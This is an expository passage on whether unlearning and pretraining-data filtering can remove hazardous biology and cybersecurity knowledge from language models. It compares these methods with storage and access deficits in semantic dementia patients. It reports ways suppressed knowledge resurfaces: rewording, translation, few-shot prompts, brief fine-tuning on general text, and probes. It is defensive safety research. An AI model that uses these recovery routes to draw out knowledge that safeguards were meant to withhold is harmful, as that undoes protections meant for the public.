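Many researchers use a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), as their working definition of dangerous knowledge. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. The version published at a conference has 3,668 questions. A longer version has 4,157, of which 2,225 are on cybersecurity, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry.

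The experts began with the steps of an attack, which for biology run from the first idea through designing, building and testing an agent to releasing it. They then wrote questions about what an attacker might need to know along the way, so an attacker's goal determined what went into the benchmark. One of the six biology topics is viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that research on them has great value for gene therapy, but included the topic because they thought wide public access to the information would bring little benefit and could do harm. This judgement about who needs the knowledge could change without any change in the facts.

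A public list of the most dangerous questions would help attackers, so Li and colleagues divided knowledge into three levels: general science, expert knowledge such as advanced virology, and actual instructions for weapons. WMDP covers the middle level. Its questions cover knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it, or forms part of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and two more checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information.

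WMDP is therefore a proxy by design. Li and colleagues tested this proxy with 122 biology questions that they had left out as too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP as a proxy, although the private questions came from the same project and had the same format.

WMDP does not test whether a model can plan an attack, carry out a long task or help someone through a conversation. Li and colleagues argue that a low score probably means a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a weapon. Some questions also give away their answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) scored 46% on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing. Three language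 models all answered 32% of the biology questions correctly when shown only the answer choices.

### Knowledge that nurses and attackers share

A nurse needs to know how a virus spreads to protect other patients, and a vaccine maker needs to know it to decide whom to vaccinate first. An attacker would need the same knowledge, so a model that has lost it can't help any of them.

Li and colleagues saw this kind of loss when they tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from two models, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B. They changed the models' internal activity on hazardous text while trying to keep it the same on Wikipedia articles. They then tested the models on WMDP and on MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects.

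| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| All of MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Both models kept most of their college biology but fell to about chance level on virology, although the virology questions were introductory.

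The method is part of the cause, because the Wikipedia articles did not train the model to preserve virology in particular. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers to preserve such knowledge, but the method worked better without them. They wanted the text to be preserved to differ clearly from the text to be forgotten, so that the model would not relearn what it had just lost. This is a sign of real overlap between general biology and the knowledge they were trying to remove.

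Ordinary subjects can overlap in the same way. When Li and colleagues removed international and professional law from Zephyr-7B, its score on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. When they removed physics, its score on mathematics hardly changed, though it started at only 34.6%. So a subject can be hard to remove because it is closely related to others, whether or not a goal defines it. A further problem with dangerous knowledge is that people want to keep the related knowledge.

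### How blurred the boundary is

Another way to find the boundary is to sort texts into hazardous and harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues did this in order to train models without the hazardous ones. They started with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from 15,231 of the papers behind WMDP's biology questions. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. Two numbers describe how well such a filter works:

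precision = hazardous documents removed / all documents removed

recall = hazardous documents removed / all hazardous documents

On a test set of papers and web pages, the filter had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%. For every 1,000 documents it removed, about 440 were hazardous and 560 were not, and it missed about 8 hazardous ones. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training data. Shilov and colleagues attribute these figures to a classifier, but the figures describe the list of terms.

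The precision depends on the mix of documents as well as on how blurred the boundary is. About 36% of the test set was hazardous, so a filter that removed everything would have had a precision of about 36%. Hazardous text is much rarer on the web. O'Brien and colleagues used a large language model to classify about 75,000 web documents that contained the listed terms, and it classified only about 11% as hazardous.

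Many of the filter's mistakes have nothing to do with knowledge shared by dangerous and harmless subjects. Even a more careful version, which passed suspicious documents to a trained classifier, removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament. A better filter could keep such documents.

The results for scientific papers are better evidence of a blurred boundary. On a test set without the web pages, precision was 58%, and the list of terms flagged roughly half of the harmless documents. Most of these were general biology papers or rewritten versions of them. Li and colleagues had chosen the papers partly by excluding those with biosecurity keywords, so papers close to the boundary were probably underrepresented.

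The trained classifier gave each document a probability of being hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues lost 5% of the documents in the final phase of training when they removed everything above about 1%, and 2% when they set the cut-off at 50%. More than half of the documents removed at the stricter setting were therefore doubtful cases, with probabilities between about 1% and 50%. Shilov and colleagues point out that unwanted content often sits inside harmless documents, which also limits what sorting whole documents can do.

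### A category narrower than any patient's loss

Patients lose broad categories such as animals, and none of the patients described earlier lost only the dangerous members of a category. The clearest successes in language models also involve broad categories. Roland and colleagues trained their virology module on about 40 million tokens of text, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text for the rest of the model. The module was small, but it covered virology as a whole, including what a vaccine researcher needs.

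Roland and colleagues would leave the module in place for trusted users. Li and colleagues similarly propose that approved researchers use the original model and everyone else use the altered one. This avoids dividing virology into safe and dangerous parts, but someone has to decide which users to trust, and everyone else loses the harmless parts as well.

In a simpler experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues separated as many as 20 topics at once, and the separation weakened only modestly as the number grew. One removable topic was "A Deadline or Time Limit", which could apply to a story about almost anything. So a category may be separable even if its members are not of the same kind, at least when every text is correctly labeled. But the removal was far from complete, because without the module for deadlines, the model still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary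 model did after 61% of its training. Presumably, most of what it needed was general knowledge of stories and language.

### Rebuilding a removed fact

Suppose a developer removes the fact that measles spreads through the air. The model would still contain the facts that people can catch measles in a room a patient has already left, and that hospitals put measles patients in rooms with special ventilation. A model that can reason could infer the missing fact from these. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove these related facts, which nurses need.

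The risk grows with the model's ability. If a model has *n* independent clues and each is enough to recover the fact with probability *q*, then

probability of recovering the fact = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With five clues and *q* = 0.2, the probability is 67%. Removing three of the clues lowers it to 36%. But for a more capable model with *q* = 0.5, the two remaining clues give a probability of 75%. Removing the same facts might therefore work on one model but fail on its successor.

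There is little direct evidence on whether models can infer missing facts from related ones. Gekhman and colleagues found that models recalled more facts when they first wrote down related ones, but nobody had removed the facts from those models. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related ability with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, so they could still understand and use hazardous information they had not learned in training. But inferring a fact is harder than finding it in an abstract. The models also had only 6.9 billion weights and were weaker than other models of that size, so they are a poor guide to what the best models could infer.

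### Facts and know-how

A baker can follow a recipe and still not know why the dough failed to rise. Laboratory work also depends on skill at finding out what went wrong, and people learn much of that skill from harmless experiments. Removing hazardous facts from a model would leave its general troubleshooting skill in place.

Li and colleagues included some questions about troubleshooting experiments, but their biology questions mainly test knowledge. They discuss the objection that an attacker's real obstacle is getting materials and equipment. They think that automation and outsourcing may make this easier in future, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around such obstacles.

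The overlap between dangerous and ordinary knowledge is clearer in cybersecurity. Nearly half of WMDP's cybersecurity questions, 1,090 of 2,225, ask the model to analyse program code or network traffic, which ordinary programmers and defenders do every day. Li and colleagues say that most cybersecurity knowledge serves both attack and defence. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were less sure that the benefits would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

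### Narrow and rare knowledge

Defenders of premise 4 can reply that a developer may need to remove only the specialist knowledge that turns general science into a weapon, such as detailed protocols, rather than every fact an attacker might use. Nurses don't need these protocols, and a long series of exact steps would be harder for a capable model to guess than a single fact about measles.

Li and colleagues think biology contains some knowledge of this kind. They suggest that a model could lose the history of bioweapons programmes with little effect on its knowledge of vaccines or general biology. For cybersecurity, they chose the text to forget by how much practical detail it contained. A language model rated each passage from 0 to 10, and they used only those rated 9 or higher. A textbook passage about hacking without clear instructions was supposed to get a low rating. Although this definition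 is narrower than "text about hacking", the models still lost much of their knowledge of computer security.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that rare knowledge is easier to keep out of a model. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can come from almost anywhere. With the 50% cut-off, their classifier would have removed only 0.94% of the main training data. They did not test the model trained this way, so it is unclear how much hazardous knowledge the model had. Models trained with the stricter filters had less knowledge of hazardous biology than unfiltered models and did about as well on general tests.

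In the most recent study, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues describe hazardous and general knowledge as "deeply entangled" in ordinary models. Yet when they moved hazardous biology knowledge into new experts in an already trained mixture-of-experts model and then deleted those experts, the model's score on WMDP biology fell by 48.4 percentage points, while its MMLU score changed by less than 3.

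This shows that much of the knowledge WMDP tests can be separated from most other subjects, but harmless virology may still have been lost. Virology is only one of MMLU's 57 subjects, so a large loss there barely changes the overall score. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Zephyr-7B lost 29.5 points on virology but only 1.5 on MMLU overall. O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology separately, using high-school and college questions. They left out virology because it overlapped too much with WMDP, so this measure can't show whether their models kept the virology that a nurse or a vaccine researcher needs.

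## Knowledge erased and knowledge out of reach

Premise 5 is that removed knowledge stays removed. But a patient or a model that fails a question may still have the knowledge. Neuropsychologists call it a storage deficit when a patient has lost the knowledge, and an access deficit when the patient still has it but can't retrieve it. Developers need the equivalent of a storage deficit, because an attacker may find a way to retrieve whatever is still in the model.

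### Signs of lost knowledge in patients

In 1979 Warrington and Shallice proposed several signs of a storage deficit. The patient fails on the same items every time, does much worse on rare words than on common ones, and loses specific information before general information. Researchers now also use cues, because someone who knows what a camel is but can't find the word often succeeds after hearing its first sounds, while someone who has lost the concept does not.

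J.B.R. saw the same 40 drawings twice in one day, identified 27 each time, and mostly failed on the same ones. If his failures had been random, about 18 drawings (2 × 27 × 13 / 40) would have changed between right and wrong. Judging by the consistency statistic that Warrington and Shallice report, only about 4 did. But when he defined the spoken names of the same objects, about 12 results differed from those for the drawings, not far below the 16 expected by chance. Warrington and Shallice concluded that he had two damaged stores, one for what he knew from seeing things and one for what he knew from words.

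In 1993 Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza objected that all such criteria depend on a theory of how knowledge is organized. For example, J.B.R. could identify some objects from drawings but not define them from their names. If the brain has only one store of meaning, those objects must still have been in it, so the same scores point to an access deficit. Consistent failure on an item is ambiguous too, because a permanently blocked route to it would have the same effect. Rapp and Caramazza thought the distinction could be useful but found the reported evidence for it far from compelling.

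Researchers still distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that patients can't reach. Shallice and Cooper write that semantic dementia and herpes encephalitis generally cause storage deficits. Researchers usually contrast these with semantic aphasia, in which a stroke damages areas that control the use of knowledge. According to *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, patients with semantic aphasia still have the knowledge but can't always use it properly, so they benefit from cues and their failures vary. *The contribution of executive control to semantic cognition* reports that people with semantic dementia tend to fail on the same items in different tasks, and that people with semantic aphasia show this pattern much less.

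Roncero, Nikelski and colleagues (2020), in *The semantic storage loss score*, turned these signs into a measure for individual patients. They asked 28 people with progressive language loss to name pictures, gave them the first two sounds of any name they missed, and then asked them to point to the objects they still couldn't name. The score combines how often the cues and the pointing succeeded with the result of a test of general mental decline. The five people with semantic dementia had the lowest scores, which indicate the greatest loss. The scores also predicted how far activity had fallen at the front of the temporal lobes, which is some independent evidence that they measure damage to stored knowledge.

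One patient can have both lost knowledge and trouble reaching what remains. In *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory*, Takahashi, Meguro and colleagues (2014) tested three women with semantic dementia on things they could match to their names when given plenty of time. On average, the women named 63% of pictures shown for 300 milliseconds and 30% of those shown for 20 milliseconds. Takahashi and colleagues took this as a sign of an access deficit on top of the lost knowledge. However, six people with Alzheimer's disease fell by about as many percentage points, from 93% to 57%, and a very brief picture may be harder to see.

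### Relearning lost words

People with semantic dementia can relearn some of the words they have lost. In *Vocabulary relearning in semantic dementia*, Hoffman, Clarke and colleagues (2015) worked with three women, M.B., J.W. and M.T. For each woman, the researchers chose 75 pictures that she had twice failed to name. She practised 50 of the names for about 20 minutes every weekday for three weeks and never practised the other 25.

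By the start of the third week, M.B. and J.W. could name almost all the practised pictures. M.T., who had the most severe naming problem, learned only about a quarter of them, and a week after the training she could name none. M.B. and J.W. remembered the words much better, though their scores declined over seven months of follow-up. They also got better at choosing the right picture for a practised word, a task they had not practised.

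The women did not recover the unpractised names. Across all the follow-up tests, M.B. got 0 of 100 right, J.W. 1 of 100 and M.T. 0 of 50. If a single obstacle had blocked all the missing names, practising some should have weakened it and brought back others. These results therefore suggest that the women had lost the names, though 50 words is little practice, and a separate obstacle could have blocked each name.

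In a second experiment, M.B. and J.W. practised with photographs, seeing one example of the object for some words and three for others. Practising with three examples made them better at naming new ones, such as an unfamiliar kind of kettle. But M.B. also began to use the practised names wrongly for similar objects, and she misnamed five things she had named correctly before the training.

Hoffman and colleagues attribute the fact that such learning is usually rigid to the brain's two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly records particular experiences, such as seeing one picture with one word. The cortex slowly extracts what many experiences have in common, and semantic dementia damages the part of the cortex that does this for meaning. The patients may therefore have learned the words mostly as pairs of pictures and sounds, without recovering much of the concepts behind them.

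Other patients have done better or worse. *Rehabilitation in semantic dementia* describes one patient whose gains had disappeared after three months and another, C.U.B., whose relearning extended beyond the practised items. A review, *Language training for oral and written naming impairment in primary progressive aphasia*, includes a study of seven patients who improved on both practised and unpractised words and kept their gains for 12 weeks. They improved more on words whose meaning they still knew. In another study from the review, four patients improved only on practised words. So some patients may have had an access deficit for part of their vocabulary.

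### What it means to remove a fact from a model

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it dated from 1949 and that a model had learned this instead. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights afterwards should not differ predictably between the two cases, so nobody could work out the year from them. In symbols,

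*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the right answer, θ stands for the trained weights, *U* is the unlearning method and *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. With two equally likely years, it ranges from 0 bits, when the weights reveal nothing, to 1 bit, when they reveal the year for certain. The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess. It would not cover the spread of measles through the air, which a model might infer from what it knows about hospital ventilation.

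This definition doesn't depend on a theory of how a model stores facts, so it avoids Rapp and Caramazza's objection. But nobody can calculate the mutual information for a large model, so researchers have to rely on tests that can miss hidden knowledge.

The simplest test is to reword the question. A model that fails one wording and reliably answers another still has the knowledge. Failure on every wording tried doesn't show as firmly that the knowledge is gone, because someone may later find a wording that works.

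Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the answer from the model's internal activity *x*. For a choice between two years, a linear probe calculates

*P*(1948) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

and training adjusts only the probe's own numbers, *w* and *b*. If it gets questions right that it did not train on, the activity contains the answer. But a probe can read only what the model computes for a given text, and the weights may hold more than that. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on some unlearned models from which other methods can still extract the knowledge.

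Relearning speed can show whether knowledge remains in a model's weights. Suppose an unlearned model needs 100 passages to reach a certain score, and a model that never had the knowledge needs 10,000. The unlearned model must have kept something that helps. Without the second model, nobody could tell whether 100 passages was fast. Researchers who train their own models can make this comparison, as Roland and colleagues did for their removable modules, but most finished models have no such comparison model. Some methods also slow further training without removing anything, which would make a model look as if it had forgotten.

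Deeb and Roger therefore use a test like the one with the unpractised words. They train the unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to lose, then test it on others, chosen so that knowing the first set doesn't help it guess the second. Any improvement on the second set must come from knowledge that was already in the weights.

### Two ways to make a model forget

The method that Li and colleagues used on Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B is called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It uses a fixed random pattern of activity, *u*, and trains the model to reduce

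loss = ‖*h*(hazardous text) − *cu*‖² + α‖*h*(ordinary text) − *h*₀(ordinary text)‖²

Here *h* is the activity in one chosen layer of the altered model, and *h*₀ is the activity in the same layer of the original. The number *c* sets the strength of the random pattern, and α sets the weight given to preserving the activity for ordinary text. The first term pushes the activity for all hazardous text towards the same random pattern, which leaves little information about the text for later layers to process. With this method, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% on hazardous biology, not far above guessing, while losing only 1.5 points on MMLU.

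Nothing in this loss requires the model to lose any facts. Training could satisfy it by adding a disturbance *r* whenever the model detects hazardous text:

*h* = *h*₀ + *gr*

where *g* is 1 for hazardous text and 0 for everything else. The weights that produce *h*₀ would be unchanged, and anything that reduced *g* would bring back all the hidden facts together. This is a simplified picture, but it makes a prediction: training on a few facts, or even on unrelated text, could restore many others. Aiming the change at the weights that seem to hold the facts might avoid this weakness.

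Erasure of Language Memory, or ELM, is the method that Gandikota and colleagues used. It relies on the model's own judgement of what belongs to the unwanted concept, and gives the model something sensible to write instead. In simplified form, the new probabilities are

new probability of a token ∝ old probability × (1 − *q*) / *q*

where *q* is the model's estimate that the text belongs to the concept once it includes that token. Suppose the concept is virology, and the original model continues "The virus spread through the" with "lungs" 60% of the time and "office" 40%. It gives the text a 90% chance of being about virology if the next word is "lungs" and 50% if it is "office", which could be about computers. The products are 0.6 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.067 and 0.4 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.4, so after rescaling, the new probabilities are 14% and 86%.

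ELM makes this change with low-rank updates, which resemble ROME's rank-one edit but add a few products of a column and a row instead of one. Scores on the erased subjects fell almost to chance, and the text stayed coherent, whereas RMU can make a model write nonsense in reply to a hazardous question. Gandikota and colleagues also report strong resistance to adversarial attacks, which try to extract the erased material from the model. Still, ELM's target, like RMU's, specifies the model's behavior rather than the contents of its weights.

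### How much comes back

Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU on Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* They compared it with gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on unwanted text. Their version of gradient ascent also included a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text. In one experiment, they used Wikipedia articles to try to remove all knowledge of biology. The table shows the share of biology questions that each model answered correctly.

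| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Best score with other prompts | After training on general web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent | 64.6% | 7.4% | 25.9% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 37.6% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 69.6% | 11.7% | 39.6% | 71.3% |

After unlearning, the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing because they often gave no usable answer, so these scores don't show a lack of knowledge. On WMDP's biology questions, Zephyr-7B scored 18.5% after gradient ascent, but 68.9% of the answers it did give were correct, about the same as for the original model. It may have answered only the easier questions, but it clearly kept some of its knowledge.

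The same problem affects the results with other prompts, which included rewordings, translations and examples of answered questions. Doshi and Stickland report that accuracy sometimes rose more than tenfold. On cybersecurity questions, for example, it rose in one case from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still worse than guessing. Zephyr-7B's best scores in the table are close to chance. Llama's best scores are well above chance, so they are better evidence of hidden knowledge, even though they are the best of many attempts.

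The last column is much stronger evidence. Further training on web text not chosen for its biology restored nearly all of the original accuracy. When the researchers repeated this after unlearning with WMDP's hazardous texts, the four models scored between 65.7% and 72.7% on its biology questions, close to their original scores. A small amount of general text could hardly have taught a model that much biology from nothing. Doshi and Stickland conclude that the unlearning methods created a filter and left the information in place.

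These methods also weakened the models' other abilities, though RMU did less damage. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text and equals e raised to its average loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Zephyr-7B's perplexity on web text rose from 7.9 to 10.3 when RMU was used to remove biology knowledge, and to about two billion with gradient ascent. Llama's rose from 13.6 to 38.6 with RMU, and its accuracy on one group of MMLU's other subjects fell from 64.1% to 54.6%.

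Deeb and Roger found that their test recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from a model's main training. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and tried RMU, a form of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers. The facts included the years of historical events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. To measure recovery, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy by that of the original model after the same further training:

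recovery rate = accuracy of unlearned model / accuracy of original model

If the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores about 62%. This measure does not correct for guessing. With four options, a model that had lost the facts would still score about 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 36%. Subtracting those 25 points from both models' scores lowers the recovery rate in this example from 88% to about 81%.

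The 88% figure applies when unlearning reduces the model's accuracy on the knowledge it should keep by no more than 5%. A harsher method might remove more, but it would also do more damage to the knowledge that developers want to keep. Both studies date from 2024 and mainly used models with seven or eight billion weights. Neither tested ELM, so they don't show how much knowledge would return after unlearning with ELM.

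### Facts that are harder to remove

Deeb and Roger also taught a model invented birthdays and then tried to remove them. They suggest that testing unlearning on facts taught after the main training may make it look more robust than it is. The text from which a model first learned a fact may be part of the reason.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, controlled the training text by teaching models facts about fictional people. One version of the text stated each fact in a single sentence, and the others stated some or all of the facts in three different wordings. Facts were harder to remove when only they, and not the facts to be kept, had several wordings. They were easier to remove when only the facts to be kept had several wordings, and also when all the facts did.

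Removing a fact was also much harder when the model had learned it in the same paragraph as facts to be kept. Putting each fact in its own sentence helped, and removing everything in a paragraph was easier than removing one fact from it. Real textbooks repeat hazardous facts about viruses in many wordings and mix them with harmless ones. But Wu and colleagues tested only facts they had added to finished models, so their results are indirect evidence about knowledge from the main training.

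### How far the comparison with patients goes

The studies of patients suggest that a good test for models is to retrain them on some of the lost items and see whether the others return. M.B. and J.W. relearned almost all the names they practised and almost none of the others, while models that had undergone unlearning regained facts that the retraining did not include. By this test, the patients had lost much more than the models had.

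Warrington and Shallice's main criterion for a storage deficit, failure on the same items in every test, would give the wrong answer for a model with a filter. A model that always picks its most likely token gives the same answer every time it receives the same question, so it would fail consistently even if the filter left all its knowledge intact. A researcher has to vary the question or the weights to find out whether the knowledge is still there.

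Relearning also works differently in patients than in models. If the hippocampus lets patients learn a word without repairing the damaged store, they can regain it quickly even though the original knowledge is gone. Further training of a model usually changes the same weights that held the original knowledge. Researchers can also copy the model and test each copy in a different way. A patient's disease keeps destroying tissue during and after the training, so gains that fade over seven months may reflect new damage as well as forgetting.

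In semantic dementia, related concepts fade together, but Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *KnowledgeSmith* that unlearning in language models mostly fails to spread beyond its target. They tested 13 models with between 1 billion and 123 billion weights on facts in four subjects, arranged from broad to specific, such as what the DNA double helix is, how it changed biology and when scientists discovered it. Their version of unlearning replaced an old answer with a new one, so the result may not hold for methods that try to remove an answer without replacing it. If it does hold, unlearning one dangerous fact would leave most of the related facts in place, and a capable model could use them to work out the missing one.

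## Whether targeting the right weights improves removal

RMU and gradient ascent left most of the knowledge in the models that Deeb and Roger tested, perhaps because these methods change the wrong weights. If a developer first found the weights that hold a fact and changed only those, the removal might last and do less damage to the rest of the model. Hase and colleagues showed that causal tracing, one method of locating these weights, is a poor guide to where an edit will work, but other localization methods could do better.

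### Editing the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues identified the feed-forward layers in which a model looks up an athlete's sport, then trained two Gemma models and one Llama model, each with seven to nine billion weights, to name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In one version, they let only the lookup layers change. In others, they let the same number of weights change, chosen by causal tracing or at random, or let the whole model change.

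When the researchers turned the questions into multiple choice, the models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than the others. The researchers also ran Deeb and Roger's relearning test, retraining the models on half the athletes and testing them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits placed by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could still recover the true sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models whose edits were placed by causal tracing.

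These results fit Guo and colleagues' suspicion that causal tracing mostly finds the components that extract an answer, so another kind of question can still retrieve the fact after those components are edited.

Their evidence is narrow. When they changed every athlete in one sport, such as turning all the basketball players into golfers, most choices of which weights to edit worked about equally well. The relearning result comes from a single task, because in the others the old answers came back either too easily or not at all, whichever weights were edited. Guo and colleagues published the work in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and later results have made its main claim look less general.

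### Why one localization method cannot check another

Editing the lookup layers worked better than editing the alternatives, but this doesn't prove that the facts were stored there. Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores which sport an athlete plays, so researchers have no known answer to check a localization method against. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing the method with an established one is circular, because the two could agree on the wrong weights.

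Repeating a single method has the same weakness. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that more than three-quarters of the modules its method selects come from the same layers on every run, but a method with a systematic error could be just as consistent.

Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by first putting the knowledge into known weights, much as Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers already understood. Researchers can also compare the effect of changing the targeted weights with the effect of changing random ones, as in a lesion study.

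### Right and wrong weights compared

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first tested three existing localization methods. They took two models, a Llama with eight billion weights and an OLMo with seven billion, and tried to make each forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Each method ranked the values *v* of the units in the feed-forward layers, and the researchers let unlearning change only the top 10%. For comparison, they also ran unlearning on a random 10%.

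To measure how firmly a model holds an answer of *n* tokens, they found the smallest number *k* of opening tokens that someone has to supply before the model completes the rest:

extraction strength = 1 − *k*/*n*

A model that needs the first four tokens of a ten-token answer to produce the rest scores 0.6. Harsher unlearning lowers this score on the forget set, but usually on the retain set too, so a comparison at one level of harshness can be misleading. The researchers therefore blended the original and unlearned weights in different proportions, plotted forgetting against retention, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off.

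Random weights did best in both models. In Llama, they scored 0.529, while the localization methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. In OLMo, they scored 0.582, while the localization methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542.

The localization methods may simply have picked the wrong weights. To find out whether the right ones would help, Lee and colleagues ran a controlled experiment:

1. They trained a model on the retain set, letting all its weights change.
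2. They picked a random 10% of the values and trained the model on the forget set, letting only those values change. Everything the model learned from the forget set therefore had to be in them.
3. They made the model unlearn the forget set by changing only those values. Then they started again from the end of step 2 and changed only a different random 10%.

They repeated this with five random seeds and four unlearning methods. The methods were RMU, negative preference optimization (NPO), direct preference optimization (DPO) and a form of gradient ascent. NPO treats the unwanted answers as bad examples, and DPO also trains the model to prefer "I don't know". The table shows the area under the curve.

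| Unlearning method | Llama, right values | Llama, wrong values | OLMo, right values | OLMo, wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The right values did better in four of the eight comparisons, and in five of eight when forgetting was compared at the point where a model had lost 5% of its general usefulness. None of the differences was close to statistical significance (every *p* > 0.3). A test with five seeds could miss a small advantage, but probably not a large one.

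The unlearning methods train only on the model's final output, so Lee and colleagues wondered whether these methods were too indirect to benefit from knowing where the knowledge was stored. To test this, they trained each feed-forward layer to match its output in the model from step 1, which had never seen the forget set. Changing the wrong values produced about as close a match as changing the right ones. They concluded that there may be no unique set of weights that must change for a model to forget.

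### How other weights can hide a fact

A feed-forward layer adds up the contributions of its units, so a change in one unit can cancel what another has learned. Suppose a question about an author activates unit A with strength 1 and unit B with strength 0.5. Training on the author has added 2 to unit A's support for the right answer. Unlearning could remove the 2, or it could leave unit A alone and give unit B a value of −4:

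1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0

The table shows the support for the right answer after each change. The reworded question activates unit B at a strength of only 0.2, and the further training raises unit B's value from −4 to −1.

| Test | Unit A changed | Unit B changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0 | 0 |
| Reworded question | 0 | 1.2 |
| Original question after further training | 0 | 1.5 |

Both models respond to the original question in the same way, although only one of them has lost the fact. Lee and colleagues' experiment may have a similar problem, because their scores measure how well a model forgets and what it keeps, but not whether the forgotten answers return after more training.

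### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues did test whether the answers return. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, with no overlap. The people had details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers. The 5% is a share of the weights outside the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks.

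They then continued training two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. They used gradient routing, so ordinary text could change every weight, but text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group.

Three groups made up the forget set and three made up the retain set, so the details to be forgotten went into 15% of the available weights. The researchers had also tried giving each group 1% or 2% of the weights, but the models then memorized too little. The researchers tested unlearning only on details that a model could reproduce.

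To measure how precisely an unlearning method hits its target, they gave every weight a score *s*, such as how much the method changed it or how far it reversed the change from the earlier training. Precision is the chance that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere, with ties counting half:

precision = *P*(*s*(inside) > *s*(outside)) + ½ *P*(*s*(inside) = *s*(outside))

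A perfect method scores 1, and a method that changes weights regardless of location scores 0.5. The researchers tried several kinds of score and reported the highest result for each method.

The paper compares three existing methods with a fourth, OracleGrad, which was given the true location of the information to be removed. SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, can change any weight. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and edits a few feed-forward layers. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change. OracleGrad changes only the weights of the forget groups, raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. The table gives the results for email addresses. "Still correct" is the share of tokens in the targeted addresses that the model still predicted correctly, and the last column is the change in the larger model's MMLU score, in percentage points.

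| Method | Precision, 1B | Still correct, 1B | Precision, 7B | Still correct, 7B | MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 0.500 | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 0.500 | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 0.512 | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 0.911 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

Across both models and all four kinds of detail, the existing methods scored between 0.500 and 0.516, and OracleGrad scored between 0.910 and 0.915. OracleGrad could have scored below 1 because it left some of its permitted weights unchanged. For example, if it left 17% of them unchanged, these would tie with the weights outside the permitted set, and its precision would be 0.83 + 0.17/2 = 0.915.

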